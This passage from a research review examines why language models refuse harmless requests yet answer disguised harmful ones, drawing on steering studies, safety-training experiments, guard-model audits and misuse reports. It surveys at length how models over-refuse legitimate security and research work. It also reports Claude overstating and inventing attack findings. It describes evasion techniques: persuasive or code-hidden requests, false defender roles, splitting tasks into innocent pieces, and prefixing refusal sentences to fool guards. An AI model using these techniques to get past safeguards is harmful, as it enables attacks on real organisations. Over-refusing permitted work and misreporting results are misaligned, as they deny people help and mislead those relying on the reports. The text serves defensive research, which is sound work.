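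*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to testing wording alone. It used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Language models wrote the new versions and checked that the aim hadn't changed, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Given eight attempts at each request, Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once but only 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 86% of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so most of the softer versions were not harmless questions on a related topic.

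Softer wording reduced both Gemma's refusals and its harm signal. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softened, the harm signal fell by 3.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation among harmless prompts, and the refusal signal fell too. It seems more likely that Gemma failed to detect the harm than that it detected the harm and answered anyway.

Another possibility is that the "harm" direction partly measures bluntness. Karne found evidence for this by steering Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Karne then left the text unchanged but added the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests to the guard's activations, and the guard flagged all of them. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

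A bluntness direction calculated only from harmless requests worked almost as well, raising the share flagged to 96%. It also raised the guard's harm signal by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the direction from harmful requests did. Bluntness alone could therefore make a request look harmful to the guard. Even after Karne removed the part of the original push that lay along the harm direction, the guard flagged 85% of the requests, so wording also affected its output in other ways.

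This is strong causal evidence that a safety classifier can use wording as a shortcut, but it comes from one guard model. Karne didn't steer Gemma, so the experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot's refusals depend on the same shortcut. Indirect wording is also different from technical wording, since a person can ask for something indirectly in everyday words or state a harmful aim bluntly in technical terms.

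No published study appears to have run these tests on technical language, and existing results support different guesses. Like indirect requests, technical language often lacks openly hostile words, so it might hide the harm. But like persuasion, it also makes a request look legitimate, and most of the successful persuasive requests in Qwen2 still registered as harmful. The answer may also depend on the subject, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk. A direction calculated from general crimes might fail to detect danger in a chemistry question even if the model represents that danger in another way.

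A suitable experiment would start with requests that a model refuses in plain language but answers in technical language. Researchers could measure the harm signal in both versions, using a direction calculated from other requests in the same field. If the signal was weaker in the technical version, they could raise it to the level of the plain version. If the model then refused, that would suggest it had originally answered because it failed to recognise the harm. If the signal was already equally strong in both versions, the problem would more likely lie in the link between recognising harm and refusing. Researchers would also need to apply the same increase to harmless technical requests, such as ordinary chemistry questions, to check that it didn't just make the model more likely to refuse in general.

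## Experiments that change the training

Steering shows what a finished model's refusals depend on. To find out how training produced that dependence, researchers train the same model on different examples, or with a different objective, and check which mistakes disappear. If refusal training covered too few kinds of request, examples of the missing kinds should help. If the model learned to refuse certain words, harmless examples that contain those words should help more.

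A successful fix has to reduce harmful compliance without raising over-refusal. Adding almost any refusal data makes a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, without making it better at telling them apart. The most informative experiments therefore compare versions of a model that differ in only one part of their training.

### Training models to reason about consequences

Wu and colleagues created CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 examples, to train models to consider the consequences of their answers. It contains 2,400 harmful requests, three-quarters of them disguised, and 1,600 harmless requests that sound alarming. Half of the harmless requests came from OR-Bench. A language model wrote the rest, on topics such as ending computer processes and defeating enemies in video games. A reasoning model then wrote five responses to each request, working through the consequences before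 each answer. The researchers dropped any request that had no safe response and kept one response for each of the others.

They also made two comparison sets from the same pool of requests, one with ordinary safety reasoning and one with the same answers but no reasoning. The table shows the error rates on CB-Bench's mismatched requests after training on each set.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmless requests refused |
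|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| **Answers without reasoning** | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| **Ordinary safety reasoning** | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| **Reasoning about consequences** | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

The rates for harmful requests count only those the model refused when the background was openly hostile, and the rates for harmless requests count only those it answered when the background was innocent. Training can change which requests meet these conditions, so the rows don't cover exactly the same requests.

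Much of the improvement on harmful requests came from added caution. With consequence training, Qwen2.5-7B answered far fewer harmful requests but refused twice as many harmless ones. The sum of the two error rates roughly measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused at random would score 100 however cautious it was. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87 before the extra training, 84 after training on answers alone, 75 with ordinary reasoning and 70 with reasoning about consequences. Mistral 7B's scores, in the same order, were 87, 83, 78 and 71.

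Both models therefore became somewhat better at telling requests apart, but more than half of that gain came without any focus on consequences. Adding that focus changed each error rate by only 2 to 5 points, which could be due to chance because CB-Bench has just 150 groups of requests. Wu and colleagues also report using a larger model to generate the consequence reasoning than the ordinary reasoning, so better writing might account for part of the advantage.

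On *XSTest*, consequence training raised the share of safe questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 65.6% to 70.6%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary reasoning and 68.7% for answers alone. Mistral 7B's share fell from 70.7% to 67.9% with consequence training and to 41.9% with answers alone. Consequence training gave the best result of the three training sets on both models, but it reduced over-refusal only for Qwen2.5-7B.

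Qwen2.5-7B got better at *XSTest*, but its over-refusal on CB-Bench doubled. The training set contained many harmless questions with alarming verbs, which is what *XSTest* tests. In CB-Bench, the alarming part is a sentence about the user's bad intentions, whereas the harmless requests that the team generated had innocent aims. The model seems to have learned to handle alarming verbs but not statements of bad intent. Some of its refusals on CB-Bench may also be reasonable responses to a stated plan to do harm.

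There is some evidence that consequence training changed which parts of a request influence the model's response. Wu and colleagues estimated how much each part influenced the first few tokens of the response, and only the model with consequence training relied clearly more on the question than on the background. The estimate comes from gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it is a rough guide to the effect of changing the wording completely.

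### Changing the examples of refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests whether over-refusal comes from the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless idea of making a video and the harmless phrase "can you help me". If every training example with these features ends in refusal, the model may learn to refuse because of them.

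The proposed remedy is to train the model on harmless requests that share those features. GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm while keeping everything else, and the researchers checked that GPT-4o would answer the new versions. This produced 248 matched harmless examples. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on the same harmful requests plus about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 8B modified to refuse very little.

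| Test | Before training | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench)** | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| **Alarming but harmless requests refused (OR-Bench)** | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| **Ordinary chat requests refused** | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| **Database tasks refused** | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| **School mathematics problems refused** | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |

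The 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 general ones but led to more harmful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* says that its method brought refusals of harmless requests below their original level, but its own results for this model show more over-refusal after training than before on all five harmless test sets. The matched examples also led to more harmful answers when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The model then answered 25.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests with matched examples and 8.2% with general ones.

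The paper attributes the model's refusals of database tasks to words such as "drop" and "execute", which are routine in database commands but can sound dangerous elsewhere. These words can't explain why the model refused nearly all the school mathematics problems, which rarely contain them. The model may instead have learned to recognise the style of Alpaca and refuse almost anything else. The matched examples would prevent this because they have nearly the same style as the harmful ones, so style would no longer predict the right response.

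A further experiment also suggests that close matching matters. The researchers replaced the matched examples with looser paraphrases that left out some of the original details. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 55% with moderately loose paraphrases and 60% with the loosest, while harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that agreed poorly with human judgement in *SORRY-Bench*. The small differences in harmful compliance are therefore uncertain, but errors from this method are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points on database tasks.

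*Refuse without Refusal* trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and varying only the form of the refusals. Most refusals in the training data begin with a stock sentence, such as an apology, and then explain what is wrong with the request. The most important variant deleted the stock sentence and kept the explanation, so the answer to a request about counterfeiting would start by stating that counterfeiting is illegal.

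Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the safe questions in *XSTest* with the stock sentence and 71% without it, rising to 80% when the explanations also named the action the user asked about. Compliance with two sets of blunt harmful requests stayed low, at 2% on both sets with the stock sentence and at 2% and 6% without it. The same pattern held in the other three models, in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

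The controls suggest that repeating the stock sentence matters as much as its meaning. When every refusal began with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 44% of the safe questions. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of similar ones raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. One-sentence explanations worked about as well as full ones, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the difference.

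In the clearest test of a wording shortcut, *Refuse without Refusal* added the stock refusal sentence only to training examples that contained one chosen word. For "shoot", this affected about 51 of the 256 examples. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", such as how to shoot a good photo, compared with 88% for the model trained on explanations alone. Its answers to harmless questions containing "kill" or "drug" hardly changed. When the experiment was repeated with four other words, the model answered fewer harmless questions containing the chosen word each time. With only 50 questions per word, the sizes of the drops are uncertain, and the models answered fewer questions about "money" whichever word was chosen. Even so, creating an association between a word and refusal on purpose provides stronger evidence than finding one in a model that somebody else trained.

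### Strengthening the harm and refusal signals

Neither of these changes to the data was meant to help a model find harm in neutral wording. HARC, the training method of Chua and colleagues, comes closer because it works on the internal signals for harm and refusal. It adds a penalty whenever either signal is too weak on a harmful request:

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

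Here *p* is the strength of the harm or refusal signal, measured as the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the corresponding direction, and *m* is the level each signal should reach. Suppose *m* is 0.5, and a harmful role-play request has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar penalty applies when either signal is above 0.

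HARC applies these penalties to the request and the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model's activations sometimes reflect harm only after it has started writing. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its responses to harmless ones close to the original model's. The method recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training changes the activations.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with plain fine-tuning on the same examples. The table shows the share of disguised harmful requests each model answered and the share of safe *XSTest* questions it refused. The average covers four kinds of disguise.

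| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Llama 3.1 8B: plain fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: HARC | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Qwen2.5 7B: plain fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B: HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| **Request hidden in code** | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| **Average of four disguises** | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
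| **Safe questions refused** | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal on these tests, while plain fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal. On a second test of over-refusal, HARC raised Llama's rate slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and lowered Qwen's from 9.4% to 4.2%. Plain fine-tuning raised the rate to 27.5% for Llama and 40.9% for Qwen.

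The comparison doesn't prove that linking harm and refusal caused the improvement. Plain fine-tuning lacked the term that keeps responses to harmless requests close to the original responses, and that term alone might explain much of the lower over-refusal. The penalty has separate parts for harm and refusal, so training can succeed by making the model better at recognising harm, more likely to refuse, or both. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the method links the two signals only indirectly.

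The training helped least with requests hidden in code. Chua and colleagues explain that these requests barely activate either direction, so the training has little to amplify. This fits their measurements, but their mathematical reason is doubtful. They say the penalty has almost no effect on activations at right angles to a direction, but cosine similarity changes fastest at that angle. Training on such requests should therefore strongly push the model to produce the missing signal. A simpler explanation is that the training data probably contained few of these requests, so the model had little practice at finding harm in them. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when calculating the directions.

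The difference persisted in the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. HARC cut compliance to below 1% for the other three disguises, but only from 68.8% to 24.2% for requests hidden in code. Hiding a request in code isn't the same as a programmer plainly asking for malicious software, but the results show that teaching a model to act on the harm it recognises gives limited protection when it doesn't recognise the harm.

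### Training on written policies

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem by giving models the reasons for refusing. Its method, deliberative alignment, trains a model on the text of the company's rules, and OpenAI first used it for the o1 reasoning model. According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier models had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, which produced poor boundaries between what they answered and what they refused.

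OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained for safety. It gives the model a safety-related request together with the relevant policy, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor responses. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge with access to the policy to score the answers.

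OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering the safe questions in *XSTest*. In one example, o1 decoded a request, recognised what the user wanted, and refused. But o1 was also a new kind of model with much stronger reasoning, so this comparison can't show how much the policy training contributed.

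*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) studied a similar idea with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers first trained the base model to refuse directly, using either 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless examples or 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless ones. They then sampled several answers to each request, instead of only the most likely one, to find out whether the model could resist unfamiliar attacks. They concluded that direct refusal training had made the model rely on superficial shortcuts. Training it to reason about each request using written safety guidelines made it considerably more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

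A model that knows a policy must also recognize when a request applies to it. OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, but when OpenAI requested the same information in two different wordings, o3 still answered one of the requests. Because o3's reward depended on whether it had correctly refused, training did little to discourage it from giving full detail once it judged a request acceptable.

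### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, change what the reward measures. Yuan and colleagues kept the general procedure of deliberative alignment but trained the model to choose between three kinds of response. It can answer fully, give general information without operational details, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward is then:

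$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by refusing with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. Suppose a user asks for a hazardous procedure, and the model could give complete instructions (*h* = 1, *s* = 0), a bare refusal (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1) or a general account of the subject and its risks (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1). Complete instructions get a reward of 0, even if the request looks like ordinary engineering. The bare refusal gets 0.1 and the general account gets 0.6, so the model learns to give the general account.

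OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The criterion used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. This comes close to judging answers by their consequences alone, although the model is still supposed to refuse when the user clearly states a harmful aim.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on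 dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

Human reviewers found a smaller effect. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

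The biology results, which are the most relevant to technical language, are less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological hazards, most of which could serve either research or misuse. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the safe answers about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale but did not make the model safer. GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3 on the same prompts. Judges rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But since the controlled comparison showed no gain in safety, GPT-5 Thinking's advantage may come partly from its greater ability or from other training.

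The method also depends on a judge that can recognise a dangerous technical answer. A judge that relied on malicious-sounding language could reward a dangerous answer written in neutral prose. The human reviewers might miss the same answers, because although they had a good record on professional tasks, Yuan and colleagues don't describe them as specialists in the prompts' subjects.

### How the results fit the four explanations

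There is strong evidence that shortcut learning explains over-refusal. Researchers created a link between a word and refusal by changing a few dozen answers, and weakened such links by removing stock phrases or adding matched harmless examples. The evidence that it explains harmful compliance is much weaker. In the toy model of a wording shortcut, one harmless example with alarming wording would make the learner ignore wording, which would correct both over-refusal and harmful compliance. But when Llama 3.1 8B was trained without stock openings, it answered far more safe questions, while its average compliance on four collections of more varied harmful requests, including disguised ones, fell only from 21% to 20%. Adding matched harmless examples increased harmful compliance. The two errors may have partly separate causes, or the models may have learned the new examples as exceptions, as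 in the experiments by Puli and colleagues.

Missing coverage is a better explanation for requests hidden in code. Plain fine-tuning greatly reduced compliance with persuasive requests but increased it for requests hidden in code, so the new refusals carried over only to the persuasive requests. Technical prose might behave like either, because it is readable English like persuasive requests but can lack any open sign of harm, like requests hidden in code. Measuring how far refusals carry over would require training a model on plain and technical versions of the same harmful requests, which none of these experiments did.

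The competing-objectives explanation correctly predicts that extra refusal data will reduce harmful answers but increase refusals of harmless requests. This happened with CS-Chain-4k, with general harmless examples and with plain fine-tuning. But HARC used the same examples as plain fine-tuning and reduced both errors on most tests, so the trade-off isn't a fixed property of the model or the data. The results for SEAR-1.5B also suggested this.

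If real ambiguity were the main problem, safe completions should help most with dual-use requests, because the model no longer has to guess whether the user is honest. The controlled comparison found this pattern in the general test but not in biology. Training can teach a model to give a useful general answer when it can't tell who is asking, but a researcher with a good reason to need the details will still not get them, because the model still lacks that information about the user.

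## Reports from real use: disguised attackers and refused professionals

A model that can't tell who is asking may help an attacker who sounds like a professional, or refuse a professional whose request sounds malicious. Developers' reports on accounts they have banned and logs of people at work show that both happen in real use. This evidence is more realistic than a benchmark, but error rates are harder to calculate from it because nobody can count the attackers who went unnoticed.

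### Attackers who posed as professionals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

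The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks, described in ordinary technical language, that each looked legitimate alone. Anthropic considers the false role the key to the deception, but it had no way to test the role, the wording and the task splitting separately, so we can't tell from this case how much the wording contributed. Real security testers make many of the same requests, and a single message may not have contained enough information for anyone to recognise an attack. The group was eventually detected because of its sustained activity.

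Even when Claude complied, the attackers didn't always get what they wanted. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some used similar disguises outside computer security. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military and civilian uses. The supplier searches and requests for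 quotes all looked ordinary.

In one case, the operator changed little more than the wording of a request. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring, so the effect on the staff would have been the same. But Claude refused the operation's most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. One would expect this from a model that responds to severity, although such a request is also hard to word innocently.

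The report's five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Their requests used the normal language of research, and Anthropic's biology classifier, a separate filter, treated them very differently:

- It blocked a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily.
- It kept a project on bird flu off the stronger models. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models instead, mostly for what the company considers clerical help.
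- It let Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.
- It barely interfered with two projects on toxins, because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to restrict research on new compounds.

Scientific prose was therefore not enough to get a request past the filter. It mattered more whether the subject was one Anthropic had built the filter to cover. The toxin projects are also a poor example of failed refusal, since they had stated medical aims and may have been genuine.

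These reports contain only cases that Anthropic caught and chose to publish, and the company describes them as notable and novel rather than typical. Anthropic also observes that openly malicious users tend to be less sophisticated. The people who disguise their aims best are probably missing from the reports. The reports also omit how many similar requests Claude refused, so readers can't calculate a compliance rate from them.

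### Defenders whom models refused

Models also make the opposite error and refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, examines this error in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, and unlike the prompts in *XSTest* and OR-Bench, they came from people trying to get a job done.

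The models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. Refusals here include deflections and vague answers. The models refused more often when a request contained one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", or when the student mentioned being authorised to do the work.

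| Feature of the request | Refused with the feature | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack-related word** | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| **Statement of authorisation** | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| **Statement of authorisation, in requests with an attack-related word** | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about analysing malicious software, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents and none about analysing logs.

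Campbell and colleagues' published numbers don't support their claim that vocabulary is the dominant predictor of refusal. Their rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 conversations contained any of the 11 words, and that those conversations accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refusals must have had another cause. Attack-related words are also an unlikely explanation for the high refusal rate for system hardening, since the researchers identified those requests by defensive terms such as "harden" and "lock down".

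Another test in the paper supports this finding. A classifier that used only the attack-related words and statements of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (AUC 0.57), while one that used embeddings of the whole request reached 0.83. The researchers conclude that models react to a request's overall similarity to harmful content rather than to single words. That is plausible, but embeddings also carry information about topic and style, so the test doesn't show which of these the models were using.

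The vocabulary comparison has two other problems. The paper describes the requests with and without attack-related words as equivalent in meaning, but it appears to compare different requests instead of matched versions of the same ones, so the requests about exploits may have been riskier. The method of counting refusals could also have widened the gap. It searched for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malicious software. In a sample of 200 responses, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%. The researchers argue that the patterns hold even if the rates are too high, but this is only safe to assume if responses were wrongly counted as refusals equally often with and without attack-related words.

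The evidence on authorisation is somewhat better, because the researchers also rewrote requests to remove the statement of authorisation while keeping the task. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But judging by the rates, only around 130 conversations contained such a statement, so the difference is about a dozen refusals. The 50% rate for requests with both features probably comes from about ten conversations. The authorisation result does agree with what Kucherenko and colleagues found when they told models that the user was a legal professional.

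Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that the models seemed more willing to help when students described an attack already under way. The effect was weak, and it disappeared if the request also contained attack-related words or a statement of authorisation.

### Why specialist vocabulary can raise refusals

In *SORRY-Bench*, technical terms made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The competition suggests that they can also make models refuse harmless requests. Both findings can be true because technical terms have different associations. Rewriting a blunt request in technical terms usually removes hostile words, but in computer security some standard terms are hostile words. "Exploit" and "payload" are ordinary professional vocabulary, but they are also likely to appear in examples of what a model should refuse.

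A model that relied on such associations could make both errors in the same field. It could help a spy who describes an intrusion as routine testing but refuse a student who needs to understand a payload, because the student's request sounds worse despite being less harmful. On this view, the model's response depends less on whether a request is technical than on whether its vocabulary appeared mostly in harmful or harmless training examples.

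Some of the difference between tasks could also be sensible. An attacker gains more from an explanation of malware than from help reading logs, so a model that weighed consequences would be more cautious about explaining malware. It would have much less reason to refuse to help secure a system.

Statements of authorisation raise a similar difficulty. The students and the spies made much the same claim, but only the students' claim was true. About 6% of the competition conversations contained a statement of authorisation. If the figure for attackers' conversations were, hypothetically, 18%, the statement would triple the odds that a user is an attacker. A model would then be right to treat it as a warning sign, but would still turn away honest users because they truthfully said they were authorised. Nobody has published the real figure for attackers, so it is unclear whether the models were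 justified in treating these statements as a warning sign or had just learned an association.

### Guard models

Most large providers run guard models alongside the main language model. These read requests, answers or both, and can block a conversation that the main model would have continued. A provider can make a guard model stricter for one subject without retraining the main model.

Anthropic restricts computer security work for everyone by default. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its general models block most of this work, and that the company is still trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code. This approach avoids having to judge intent from the text, but it also blocks many professionals.

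van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes what this is like for a user. The author, who writes a German blog about IT security, was working in Claude Code when a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of a response and handed the session to the weaker Opus 4.8. The notice on the screen acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. According to the blog, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may trigger them without having typed anything suspicious. This is one person's experience, but it shows that over-refusal of professionals didn't end with the models of 2024.

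Guard models can also learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets that developers use to train guards to judge answers. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard trained on this data could learn that any answer containing a refusal is safe, even if the rest of the answer is dangerous. Such mixed answers do occur, and Xie and colleagues had to allow for them in their scoring.

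To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a sentence of refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers. They tried three such sentences on each answer, and three control sentences that expressed no refusal, such as a fact about Paris. The table shows how many answers a guard flagged at first but passed after at least one of the three additions.

| Guard model | Training data | Missed after a refusal sentence | Missed after a control sentence |
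|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuard 7B** | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| **GuardReasoner 1B** | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| **GuardReasoner 8B** | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| **Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B** | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| **Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B** | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught only 67% of the harmful answers, so the refusal sentences made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. The effect also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed what is in their training data. Within a model family, smaller guards were generally more vulnerable.

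The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were barely affected. That dataset includes 5,200 extra safe answers that explain a danger, offer an alternative or change the subject, which makes a stock refusal a less reliable sign of safety in the training data. More varied refusals had a similar effect on chatbots in *Refuse without Refusal*. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation that training data made the difference but doesn't prove it.

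Feng and colleagues also repaired much of the damage without retraining the guards. They switched off the internal components that contributed most to the shortcut, which reduced the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised real refusals almost as well as before. But the researchers used the same three sentences to find the components and to test the repair, so the repair may work less well on other phrases.

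The study concerns refusal phrases in answers, not technical language in requests, and it didn't test the private filters that companies such as Anthropic use. But together with Karne's finding that Qwen3Guard responded to bluntness, it gives good reason to doubt that a classifier will judge consequences just because it is separate from the chatbot. A guard and a chatbot trained on data with the same gaps may miss the same requests.

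On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Wei and colleagues made this argument for safety-capability parity in 2023, and the pause applies it to a release decision.

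### Verified access and the review of accounts

Better filters can't recover information that a request doesn't contain. After reviewing its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. Wybitul proposed a similar approach in 2025. Such programmes could give professionals the details that safe completions leave out.

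Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three levels of access, and vetted security professionals apply for the one that suits their work. They get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks and, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), accept closer monitoring in return. The same technical question can therefore be answered for one account and blocked for another. A provider should want this if the danger depends on who is asking, though it would seem inconsistent in a test based only on the text.

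Verification makes approved accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that criminals already trade in stolen access to AI models and have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes. Professional credentials also don't show how someone will use an answer. The people in the biology cases were real scientists, some of them at credible institutions, so checking their qualifications might not have excluded them. Anthropic therefore wants evidence about institutions as well as individuals.

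Providers can also look at what an account does over time, which helps when a user has split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding separate ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They didn't multiply the ratings because a zero for intent would then make the whole score zero, even for an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a working computer worm. An account can therefore rank as dangerous because of what Claude helped the user do, even if nothing in the messages sounds malicious.

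The most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary by the kinds of technique they used. The Chinese spying group received the maximum risk score of 100, but its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected those techniques into a largely automatic operation. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Guru and colleagues designed the score and included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these results don't show how well the method would pick out attackers among ordinary customers.

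Anthropic now combines these approaches. It blocks individual requests for plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, and directs riskier dual-use work to the verification programme. Account reviews inform both. But reviews require stored conversations, and some business customers use services that keep none. Reviews also tend to come late. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, it had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. The operator behind the blocked virus application was using Anthropic's models again within days.
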